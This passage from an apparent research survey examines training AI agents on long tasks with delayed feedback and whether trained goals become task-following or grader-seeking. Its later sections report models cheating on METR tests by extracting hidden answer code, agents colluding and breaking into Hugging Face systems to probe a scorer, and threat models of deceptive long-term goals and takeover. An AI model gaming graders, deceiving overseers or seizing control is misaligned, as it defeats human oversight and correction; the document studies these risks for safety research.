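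MONA does not prevent a single action that fools the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has a reason to influence the approval it gets. A system trained this way also misses good plans that the overseer cannot understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled leading players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they did not recommend the method for current systems. Their experiments used two-step tasks with a language model or a short game on a grid, so they do not show how well an overseer could judge actions whose effects take years.

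### Newer methods for long agent tasks

Two methods from 2026 give an agent more information about individual steps. Jiang and colleagues' method, hindsight policy optimization, starts from the observation that two differently worded searches may have the same purpose. It represents each step as a point in a space where steps with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares the steps in current attempts with those in successful ones, and gives more credit to steps that resemble the successes. The final weight combines a score E for the whole attempt with a score S for the step:

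(E + ωS) / (1 + ω),

where ω sets how much the step counts. If an attempt fails and gets E = −1, but one of its steps gets S = 1.5, then with ω = 1 that step has a weight of +0.25. Training encourages the good step despite the failure.

On seven sets of questions that required searching for answers, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 39.5 per cent with GRPO, 40.5 with PPO and 44.1 with the new method. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the figures were 87, 89 and 93 per cent. A version that compared steps with a fixed collection of past successes did about as well and could learn even when every current attempt had failed, which could be useful where successes are rare or slow to arrive. But a step's resemblance to past successes is itself a proxy for whether it helped. A police system could get credit for steps that look like those taken in years with few reports, even if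 those steps weren't what lowered the number of reports.

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, instead change the training environment, which sometimes suggests the next action early in training, such as entering the laboratory. Later, it sometimes adds information about the agent's progress. They then test the agent without this help. Across six combinations of model and training method, the average gain was 2.82 percentage points. Some results got worse, particularly where the agent should have noticed that a request lacked essential information. In one case the score fell from 41 to 34 per cent, and the researchers suspect that the agents had become too ready to follow cues.

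Both methods address long horizons more than slow feedback, because the agents finished each task and got a score within the training run. Suggesting the right next action also requires someone who already knows it, and that person is much easier to find for a school science experiment than for a new health policy.

### What replaces the late result

The methods differ in whose judgement, or which proxy, determines the score before the result is known.

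| Method | What stands in for the late result | What it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | Values learned from earlier rewards | States that used to precede reward |
| Surrogate index | Early measures, weighted by old records | Ways to move those measures alone |
| Simulation | The designers' model and chosen score | Actions that work only in the model |
| Historical plans | Results that an institution recorded | Familiar plans with good records |
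| Process-based feedback | A reviewer's opinion of the work | Plans that sound convincing |
| MONA | An overseer's forecast at each step | Steps whose value is easy to see |
| Hindsight policy optimization | Resemblance to successful attempts | Steps that look like past successes |
| Enriched feedback | Designers' hints, then the task's own score | Following suggestions too readily |

A reviewer, an overseer or a simulator can take account of goals that nobody can measure in the world. Methods that learn from recorded results can take account of a goal only if someone has found a way to record whether it was met. Sigerson and colleagues advise companies to run at least a few long experiments to check their early measures. A city can do this by commissioning a crime survey after five years, but no such check exists for the advice given to Bob.

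## Whether skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones

A vaccination campaign involves hundreds of decisions, but most methods that replace a late result with quicker feedback let a system practice only a few of them at a time. The usefulness of this practice depends partly on how skill at single steps combines over a long task.

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. If its mistakes are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability

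P = pⁿ.

At 99 per cent reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it does so about 90 per cent of the time. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p,

or about 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. An improvement that would barely register in a test of single steps therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible, without any training on long tasks. If all long work were like this, the transfer Ngo hoped for would be almost automatic.

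On real tasks, the formula is too pessimistic when an agent can correct its mistakes or when tasks vary in difficulty. If an agent makes mistakes on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, it leaves uncorrected errors in only 0.1 per cent of steps, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. If an agent gets 99.9 per cent of steps right on half its tasks and 98.1 per cent on the other half, its average is 99 per cent, but it completes about 53 per cent of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37 per cent given by the formula. The formula is too optimistic when later steps are harder than earlier ones, because the agent has more to keep track of or because an early mistake misleads it.

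### Chains of short problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder later steps can be. They gave a language model with 3 billion parameters chains of school mathematics problems. In one chain, the answer to the first problem is a babysitter's earnings, which set the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the answer to the second is the length of a letter in the third. The model solved 82.79 per cent of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54 per cent of two-problem chains and 56.75 per cent of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.06 and 20.07 per cent.

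They conclude that improving the accuracy of each step, an approach they associate with Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, may not be enough. In their model, the probability that the reasoning is still correct after j problems is

s_j = p · σ_j · s_{j−1},

where p is the reliability on a single problem and σ_j is the reliability of whatever else the j-th problem in a chain requires, such as carrying the right number forward. If errors were independent, σ_j would be 1. The figures for two-problem chains imply

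σ₂ = 0.3506 / 0.8279² ≈ 0.51.

More training on single problems raised p to 0.868 but left σ₂ at about 0.49. Training on single problems and then on pairs raised σ₂ to about 0.76. The model needed practice at joining problems together, which training on single problems did not provide. Some of the original drop may have occurred because inserting one answer into the next question can produce awkward numbers that make the question harder.

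Motwani and colleagues then lengthened the chains in stages, from one problem to five, and scored only the final answer. Accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.57 to 9.82 per cent. The model also improved, though not by much, on chains longer than any it had yet trained on. After training on chains of up to three problems, it solved 15.55 per cent of four-problem chains, compared with 6.70 per cent before. After training on chains of up to five, it solved 2.22 per cent of eight-problem chains, compared with none.

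Training only on five-problem chains from the start didn't work because the model rarely solved one. Under the reinforcement learning update described earlier, if every attempt at a task scores 0, the average is also 0, so every attempt gets a weight of 0 and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 3.57 per cent, a group of eight attempts contains no success about three times out of four. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain if training starts at full length, but only in proportion to the length if training proceeds in stages.

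The training also helped with some tasks that were not chains of school problems. Accuracy rose from 5.10 to 10.52 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary school students, and from 22.90 to 47.10 per cent on propositional logic puzzles. It fell slightly on geometry puzzles, from 3.70 to 2.60 per cent.

### When a longer task looks different

Each problem in Motwani and colleagues' chains depends on the one before, so the model has to carry results forward. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) removed most of that burden and still found a sharp failure. They gave models workflows that process tables of data, with steps such as sorting the rows or deleting a column. At each step the model sees every table produced so far and chooses which of two possible actions can go next. If it chooses wrongly, the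 software rejects the action and the model can try again, up to a limit of twice the number of required steps.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on four-step workflows, completed all 20 test workflows of that length, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. After training on workflows of the matching length, with the same total number of example actions, it completed all 20 at eight steps and 17 of 20 at sixteen, so a model of that size can learn the longer workflows.

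To find the cause, the researchers started the model trained on four steps partway through the sixteen-step workflows, with all earlier steps done correctly, and asked only for the next action. Beyond the fourth step, it was right 50.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two options. When they hid the contents of every table except those needed for the correct next action, its accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent, and it completed 18 of the 20 workflows. The model had learned the operations well enough, but could not pick out the right one when there were more tables than in training.

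Hiding the other tables also gives the model a hint about which ones matter. When Nie and colleagues put the same hint into words and left all the tables visible, the model improved but still did worse than it had with the other tables hidden. They also trained models on sixteen-step workflows with the irrelevant tables hidden. In each of three training runs, the model completed all 50 test workflows when those tables were hidden and none of the same 50 when it could see everything. The workflows were the same length in training and testing, so a change in what the model sees can be enough to make it fail.

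This is worrying for the step from ten-day plans to ten-year ones, which accumulate budgets, records and old commitments that no ten-day plan contains. But the failure may be partly a weakness of small models. A model with 27 billion parameters and no training on these workflows completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step workflows with every table visible, though the models differed in more than size. In a separate test in a simulated science laboratory, training with a reduced view improved the choice of actions in both the reduced and full views.

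In another test of longer episodes, *TAPE* (Pan, 2026), agents change the cells in a black-and-white strip one at a time, and a hidden rule updates the whole strip after each move. Pan trained the agents with a limit of 32 moves and tested them with 64. Success rates were between 3 and 8 per cent throughout. The paper describes a relative drop of 10 to 20 per cent at the longer limit, but the rates it lists fell by only about 4 to 6 per cent under familiar rules and 14 to 15 per cent under new ones. An episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so a higher limit gives it more chances without forcing it to make a longer plan. The drop is therefore weak evidence about long tasks.

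### Working in short stretches

If models fail on long tasks because the conditions are unfamiliar, one remedy is to arrange the task so that the model never sees anything much longer than its training examples. A model trained to reason in at most 16,000 tokens tends to stop near that length even when a problem needs more work, and often repeats itself if it continues. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) have the model reason for a while, summarise its progress in a paragraph or two, discard the reasoning and start again from the problem and the summary.

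Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way. Its accuracy on problems from the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition rose from 40 per cent with 16,000 tokens of reasoning to nearly 70 per cent with 512,000. On another set of competition problems, it rose from 41 per cent to 58 per cent with 256,000 tokens. They report that earlier methods usually stopped helping at three or four times the training length. The later rounds weren't entirely new to their model, because its training had included restarting from stored summaries. The model also did better on science questions, although it was trained only on mathematics.

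Part of this ability comes from the procedure, since the model improved when it worked in rounds even before the special training. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks in *The Horizon Gap*. They consider it an open problem how much of a system's success on these tasks comes from the model and how much from the "harness", the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its notes and restarts it after errors.

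A summary of a mathematics problem can leave out most of the reasoning, because the problem stays the same and the model can check an old result again. Leaving details out of a summary is riskier for a police department's plan. In the first year, the system may discard a complaint from one neighbourhood because it seems too minor for a two-paragraph summary. By the fifth year, that complaint could explain why nobody there talks to the police.

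### Lengthening the tasks in stages

Developers can also train a system on longer tasks as it becomes ready for them. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates practice tasks that involve several online services. For example, an agent might book a flight and a hotel, then use the arrival time and the hotel's location to choose a restaurant. Training begins with tasks in one service, adds a second and a third, and then combines services from different kinds of business. No task requires more than 14 tool calls (uses of a service).

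Yu and colleagues tested models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on tasks of 16 to 18 calls and of 24 to 28. As training advanced through the stages, the two larger models passed a growing share of the checks on both sets of tasks, but the smallest got worse on the longer tasks late in training. Because the scores count checks passed, a model could score well without completing the task, for example by booking the flight and hotel but choosing a restaurant on the wrong side of the city. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show that the models can reliably complete much longer tasks.

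They also tested new combinations of familiar services, counting a task as a success only if every part was right. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 28 percentage points on combinations it had trained on and 16 on new ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained about 7 and 5. More than half of each model's gain therefore carried over to new combinations, though the smaller model gained little even on the ones it had trained on.

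In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters on far longer tasks. The model had to reproduce the results of published machine learning papers by reading the paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A complete attempt can take about 12 hours. They used reinforcement learning with a time limit, which they raised in stages. The model's score on PaperBench, which tests this kind of work, rose from 55.92 to 62.59.

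Most of the model's improvement came before the reinforcement learning, when it learned to imitate thousands of long attempts by a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues had cut these attempts into overlapping pieces. Imitation raised the model's score from 38.63 to 55.92, a gain of 17.29 points, compared with 6.67 from the staged time limits. The method therefore shows how to train on long tasks when good examples of them already exist.

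### When distant goals make training worse

Training directly on long-term goals can do harm even where data exist. Robotics researchers often take an action from a recording of a robot's movements and treat a state the robot reached later as the goal it had been pursuing. They then train a system to choose that action when given the goal and the state the robot was in when it acted. The goal can be a state from one second later or one minute later.

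*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) varied the distance to the goal in simulated tasks such as rearranging cubes. At test time, a perfect planner divided each task into nearby goals, so no system had to aim far ahead. Systems trained by imitation on distant goals were still much worse at reaching the nearby ones. The drop was smaller for systems trained with reinforcement learning.

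A distant goal gives little information about what to do now. Zhou and colleagues measure this with I(A; G | S), the average number of bits that the goal G gives about the action A when the system already knows the current state S. Suppose a robot turns left or right at a junction equally often, and the goal is a position it later reaches. Its position a second later shows which way it turned, which is one bit. If after a minute it is on the matching side only 75 per cent of the time, its position gives about 0.19 bits. If after an hour it could be anywhere, its position gives none. A system that trains mostly on such distant goals can learn to ignore all goals, even those a metre away.

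Information about early actions disappears because different actions can lead to the same later state. Someone can move three objects in six different orders, and nobody can tell from the finished arrangement which order they used. Long-term records of hospitals and cities probably have the same weakness. Two police departments with similar crime figures after ten years may have begun with very different reforms, so a system might learn less about its first decision from Christiano's historical plans than the number of plans suggests. Zhou and colleagues found that a system training on distant goals did better across a set of 16 simulated environments when it also learned from one trained only on nearby goals.

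Another way to reach distant goals is to join short recordings together. Suppose one recording shows a robot going from a kitchen to a hall and another shows it going from the hall to a garden. A person can see that the garden is reachable from the kitchen, but a system that only imitates whole recordings has never seen that trip. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, train a model to predict which states the robot might reach after a random number of steps. The probability of looking k + 1 steps ahead is

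(1 − γ)γᵏ,

so with γ = 0.99 the model looks 100 steps ahead on average. It learns from the next recorded state together with its own prediction from that state, much as temporal-difference learning does with rewards. The researchers then use the predicted states as extra goals in training.

Average success on unfamiliar tasks that combined several recordings rose from 31 to 79 per cent in navigation, from 29 to 56 per cent when the system had to work from images, and from 13 to 52 per cent in handling objects. The method could use ten one-year records of cities to cover ten years only if each record began with a city in roughly the same condition as the city at the end of the previous one.

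### METR's time horizons

All these experiments use small models or narrow tasks. The best-known evidence about the strongest models comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures up to February 2026, and *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) gives two later ones.

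| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to more than 270 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The most recent values are much less certain. For Opus 4.6, METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. As The Decoder explains, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or longer. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol is so wide because the result depends heavily on how METR treats the model's attempts to cheat, as it reported in June (METR, 2026).

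Even an exact horizon would be easy to misread, because it is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and most work requires greater reliability. If errors are independent and spread evenly over a task, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 3 hours and 50 minutes, and 99 per cent of tasks that take about 10 minutes.

By September, METR was testing new models on other kinds of task. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five, including a restricted version of a popular AI research contest and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and wrote that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains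 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

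The time horizons are strong evidence that models can now do much longer tasks than a few years ago. They don't show how the models learned to do them, since companies may have trained the models on tasks just as long. They also don't show what happens when feedback is slow, because METR's tasks, as Lee points out, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Even the newer judgement tasks involve little waiting, because a researcher can read a proposed test and decide the same day whether it is useful. According to Newsroom America's summary, developers have more trouble using reinforcement learning when they can't define success clearly or must wait a long time to check it, for example when a model has to decide what a research project should study next.

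### Testing slow feedback directly

None of the training experiments above changed the delay before a score separately from the length of the task. Forecasting would make this possible, because the work can be equally short whether the answer arrives next week or next year. A forecaster gives a probability f that something will happen, and the outcome o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average of

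(f − o)²

over many questions, so lower is better.

The distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so a forecaster's score can get worse with lead time even if its skill carries over. A fair test compares the forecaster with a simple rule, such as always giving the historical frequency. Suppose a model's error is 0.10 on questions about next week, where the rule's is 0.15, and 0.20 on questions about next year, where the rule's is 0.25. The model's error is a third lower than the rule's at one week, but only a fifth lower at one year.

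To test transfer, developers could train one model only on questions that resolve within a month and another on questions that take a year, then give both a new set of year-long questions. The difference in their accuracy would show how much is lost by relying on quick feedback. The experiment would also test Christiano's guess that a one-day predictor could learn to predict 100 days ahead with a moderate amount of extra training. Developers could use old questions instead of waiting for new ones to resolve, but only if the answers weren't already in the model's pretraining text.

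Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), which Sinha and colleagues cite, is a better test of action because it measures whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine business coherently over a long period. The agent must track stock, prices and suppliers, and a bad purchase may not hurt the business until much later. But developers see the final balance as soon as the program stops, so success would again be evidence about the agent's horizon more than about slow feedback.

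The Netflix study described earlier comes closer, because it compared conclusions after 14 days with actual results after 63. But it tested a way of choosing between changes to a service, not whether a system trained on two-week results can plan for two months. A direct test would train one system to run part of a real business on results that arrive within a week, train a second on slower results, and compare how well the business was doing under each a year later.

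### Which routes to longer tasks have support

Christiano expected systems to reach longer horizons in several ways, and the experiments support some of these ways better than others. The experiments also differ in how far each system had to generalize beyond its training.

| Experiment | Model size | Longest in training | Longest in testing | Ratio | Result at the longest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
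| Nie and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 4 steps | 16 steps | 4 | None of 20 completed |
| Motwani and colleagues | 3 billion | 5 problems | 8 problems | 1.6 | 2.22 per cent solved, up from 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | 8 billion | 14 calls | 28 calls | 2 | More checks passed |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | 16,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens | 32 | Nearly 70 per cent solved |

Christiano's step from 100 days to 10,000 is a 100-fold increase, and his step from one month to two years is a 24-fold increase. Only Wu and colleagues' model managed an increase that large, and it did so by working in stretches no longer than those in its training.

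Gradually lengthening the training tasks has the most support. It helped on chains of problems, tasks across several services and attempts to reproduce research. But it requires a score at each new length. Developers can score 12-hour programming tasks, and month-long plans if they are willing to wait. For two-year tasks, the method needs the same slow feedback that transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

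The results for abstraction are promising, but the systems had more outside help. Wu and colleagues' model wrote its own summaries, but people decided that it should work in rounds. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a perfect planner divided the task into nearby goals. A system facing a new ten-year task would have to divide it up itself.

Christiano's approach of running a short-term predictor repeatedly has less support in its simple form. Lawson and colleagues got good results by predicting distant states in one step, and note that generating long sequences of experience with world models has proven difficult. Deduction has about as much support. Motwani and colleagues' model became better at logic puzzles after training on school arithmetic, which fits Christiano's view that deduction carries over to unfamiliar material. But before that training, it got most answers wrong when a problem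 took two or three steps of simple deduction.

None of these training experiments tested the strategy of gathering money and influence first and using them later, because the agents had nothing to save up. A simulated business could test it, since money an agent earns in the first month can buy inventory in the tenth month. If an agent trained only on one-month runs still built up capital in the early months of a one-year run, that would be the first sign that skill learned on short tasks can carry over to long ones in this way.

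## Whether the goal that carries over is the task or the rating

An agent could learn to save money on short runs, keep doing so on long ones, and spend the money on any goal. Ngo hoped that a system trained on quick tasks would learn the goal of following instructions. Christiano thought it might learn the goal of getting high ratings. He also considered a system whose real goal is unrelated to its tasks, and which scores well only because doing so will help it later.

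### Three goals behind the same program

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair its payroll program, which gives part-time staff too little holiday pay. In training, tests run the repaired program on 20 imaginary employees, and the agent scores 1 if all the payslips are right. One agent wants to do what the company asked, and another wants the highest possible score. A third wants as many copies of itself as possible to exist in 30 years, and expects developers to copy systems that score well.

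If the tests are sound, the surest way to score 1 is to repair the program, so all three agents repair it. The reinforcement learning update strengthens whatever led to the repair, including each agent's motive. The agents behave differently from one another only when circumstances change.

| Situation | Wants to follow the instruction | Wants a high score | Wants copies in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
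| The tests are sound | Repairs the program | Repairs the program | Repairs the program |
| The agent can see the 20 expected payslips, and nobody will look at the code | Repairs the program | May write the 20 answers into the program | Does whatever makes developers keep it |
| Nobody will score the work | Repairs the program | Has no reason to take trouble | Repairs the program if that still earns trust |
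| Nobody can correct the agent any more | Repairs the program | Secures high scores for itself | Makes copies |

The lower rows of the table matter more for slow tasks. A ten-year plan includes long periods when nobody scores the work, and its results may come too late for anyone to correct the agent.

These are pure cases. A real model could have several goals at once, or a set of habits that do not form a goal.

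### Why training might favour long-term goals

In the 2022 discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano explained how a system could acquire a long-term goal even if developers scored only short tasks. Suppose a system has some arbitrary goal for the distant future partway through training. It will usually achieve more of that goal if it still has the goal when developers release it. Gradient descent changes systems that score badly, so the system has a reason to score well.

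Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with two systems whose goals differ from what training rewards. A system that looks only one step ahead takes the action that serves its goal and gets a low reward, and training changes it until it takes the rewarded action. A system that looks further ahead takes the rewarded action from the start, so training does little to change it. It can then switch to the action that serves its goal once training is over.

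Christiano concluded that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead to good scores, but only a very narrow range of short-term goals would. An agent that likes short programs will lose points whenever the right program is long. An agent that wants copies of itself in 30 years will write the long program to score well, and so will one that wants a monument on the moon. Tests of behaviour would not easily steer training away from such long-term goals, because an agent trying to score well will do whatever the tests reward.

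He estimated about a 25 per cent chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. He called the argument speculative but plausible, and expected researchers to learn much more about it over the next five to ten years.

Which goal training finds depends on how likely training is to reach each goal, as well as on how many goals produce good scores. If 999 of 1,000 such goals are long-term, but training is 10,000 times more likely to reach the one short-term goal than any particular long-term one, then the short-term goal is about ten times as likely as all the long-term goals combined.

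Edelman gave a reason to expect such a difference. An agent with an unrelated goal has to work out during each task that scoring well will serve that goal, and then how to score well. An agent that wants to do the task can learn how from thousands of earlier attempts, through gradient descent. He expected the second kind of agent to score better. Developers might also penalise systems for unnecessary computation, or, if a system stored its goal in a separate part, discourage that part from representing distant outcomes. He thought a system was more likely to follow many rules of thumb than to pursue one hidden objective. He added that the argument would defeat his and Barak's position only if this kind of deception occurred extremely consistently.

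Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much less dangerous, and thought it more likely than consistent deception, especially if developers tried to prevent it. But he worried that people might be unable to tell deceptive systems from those that only pursue high scores. If the score-seeking systems proved unreliable in practice, developers who kept whatever worked could end up selecting the deceptive ones.

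Barak objected that current methods almost rule out long-term goals. A model with 100 billion parameters needs very roughly 100 billion updates, so developers must use a score they can calculate quickly. Christiano thought this would hold back complex skills that a model can learn only from slow results. But a goal is much simpler than a skill, and a model that has learned from text how the world changes over decades could start to pursue a distant goal after little extra training.

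### What researchers predicted in 2022

In the same year, the researcher Ajeya Cotra described an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex on many different tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. She predicted that Alex would understand how people were training it and would look safe while they were in control, but would knowingly go against their wishes whenever this raised its reward. Once Alex could protect its own rewards, the same strategy would lead it to seize power. If people caught and punished an early attempt, Alex might only become more patient.

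Cotra argued that a takeover was more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, this training method is enough to produce such systems, and developers take only basic precautions. She assumed the racing and the basic precautions as a starting point for discussion, not as a forecast. In her story, Alex scores well first and takes control later whether it wants reward or something else.

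Ngo and colleagues made some predictions that researchers can test sooner. They expected models to behave as intended most of the time and exploit scoring flaws only where the models predicted supervisors would not notice. They also thought a model might learn to aim at influencing the scoring process itself, such as the number a supervisor records, because this earns reward whatever behaviour the developers are trying to encourage. They expected it to become hard to tell a better-behaved model from one that cheats more subtly, because punishment teaches a model which misbehaviour people can detect.

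### Cheating on METR's tests

Models now exploit flaws in scoring often enough to interfere with measurements of their ability. METR (2026) gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating its attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
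| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these values a robust measurement. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

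This result is strong evidence about the model's behaviour but weaker evidence about its goal. A model whose goal is a high score would cheat like this, but so would one that repeats tricks it learned in training without representing a score at all. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A model whose goal is to follow instructions might cheat less when a task explicitly forbids it, but so might one whose goal is a high score, because the warning suggests that someone will check.

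METR was testing the model's ability, not its alignment, but noted that the model also concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model did these things so openly, since OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Ngo and colleagues had predicted this difficulty.

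### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to want

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Cotra and another METR researcher investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to over 1,000 of the agents' transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

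A mistake in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. An agent that wanted to follow its instructions could have reported this and stopped. These agents instead looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them. They had already worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but believed the scorer would also check how they found them. According to METR, the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing answers.

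OpenAI had not set up the check that worried the agents, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to get past a scorer they had only imagined. This is better evidence of rating-seeking than a single trick would be, because a habit of cheating would not by itself explain why the agents rejected an easy cheat that they expected the scorer to catch. In every case METR saw where the agents wrote about altering their own records, they wrote about fooling the automatic scorer, not people.

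But the agents also acted for reasons other than their own scores. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances to get information for the group, although many of these agents expected to fail anyway. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one agent reasoned that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

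The incident is also weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's transcripts covered only those that used the message board. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and described these analysis agents as often unreliable. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't show whether the agents had learned to value scores or had developed the aim in response to an impossible task.

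### Models that reason about their graders

A model's written reasoning can show that it is thinking about a grader, but not always why. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might be scoring or supervising the model, beyond anything in the scenario it was given. OpenAI observed elaborate metagaming by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving a model's abilities. In some scenarios, the researchers could no longer easily tell whether the model thought it was in training.

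One critic asked what it could mean for a model to reason outside a scenario. A model receives text that some real process produced, and a capable model will consider what that process might be, including whether it is a test. The model may still care about the task, just as a student who wonders what the examiner is looking for may still care about history.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how hard it is to tell whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly guesses at what the testers want it to think they want, and a reader can find support there for nearly any interpretation. Reading an agent's reasoning is therefore unlikely to show whether it wants a high score or copies in 30 years.

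### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can get closer to identifying a model's motive by changing its beliefs and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They use "reward-seeking" to mean that a model forms an idea of what its grader rewards and acts on it, which is close to what Christiano called rating-seeking.

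The researchers began with a choice of programming style. Python programmers can often write the same operation as a "for-loop" or as a more compact "list comprehension". The researchers trained a model on invented articles and textbooks which stated that graders reward comprehensions. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, or reading about comprehensions may simply have made it more likely to write them.

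To rule out these explanations, the researchers set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learned that graders prefer comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f),

where rate_f is how often the model uses feature f, here comprehensions. G_f means that the grader prefers this feature, and D_¬f that the other authority prefers its opposite. If one copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of about zero, but so does one that gives them equal weight.

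Højmark and colleagues ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, whether the grader was opposed by the user, the company's leadership or an invented EU regulation. When two of these non-grader authorities opposed each other, the gap between them stayed small. So reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to graders, not to authority in general.

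Little is at stake in a preference about style, and a model might reasonably let a grader decide it, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, the model suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. In both, the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether the model believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task.

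To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. The training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b. It made far less difference in Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating less deeply. A model can therefore learn to cheat without becoming much more responsive to graders. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without considering who scores it.

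These are the best results so far on motive, because the researchers changed only what the models believed and the behaviour changed with it. They don't show why a model seeks approval. The definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect another goal, so the test can't distinguish rating-seeking from Christiano's hidden long-term goal. The versions of o3 also had no safety training, and such training might have reduced the gap.

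The researchers found related evidence in Anthropic's reports on its own models. A monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, and that this can affect what it does.

### Changing the instruction instead of the score

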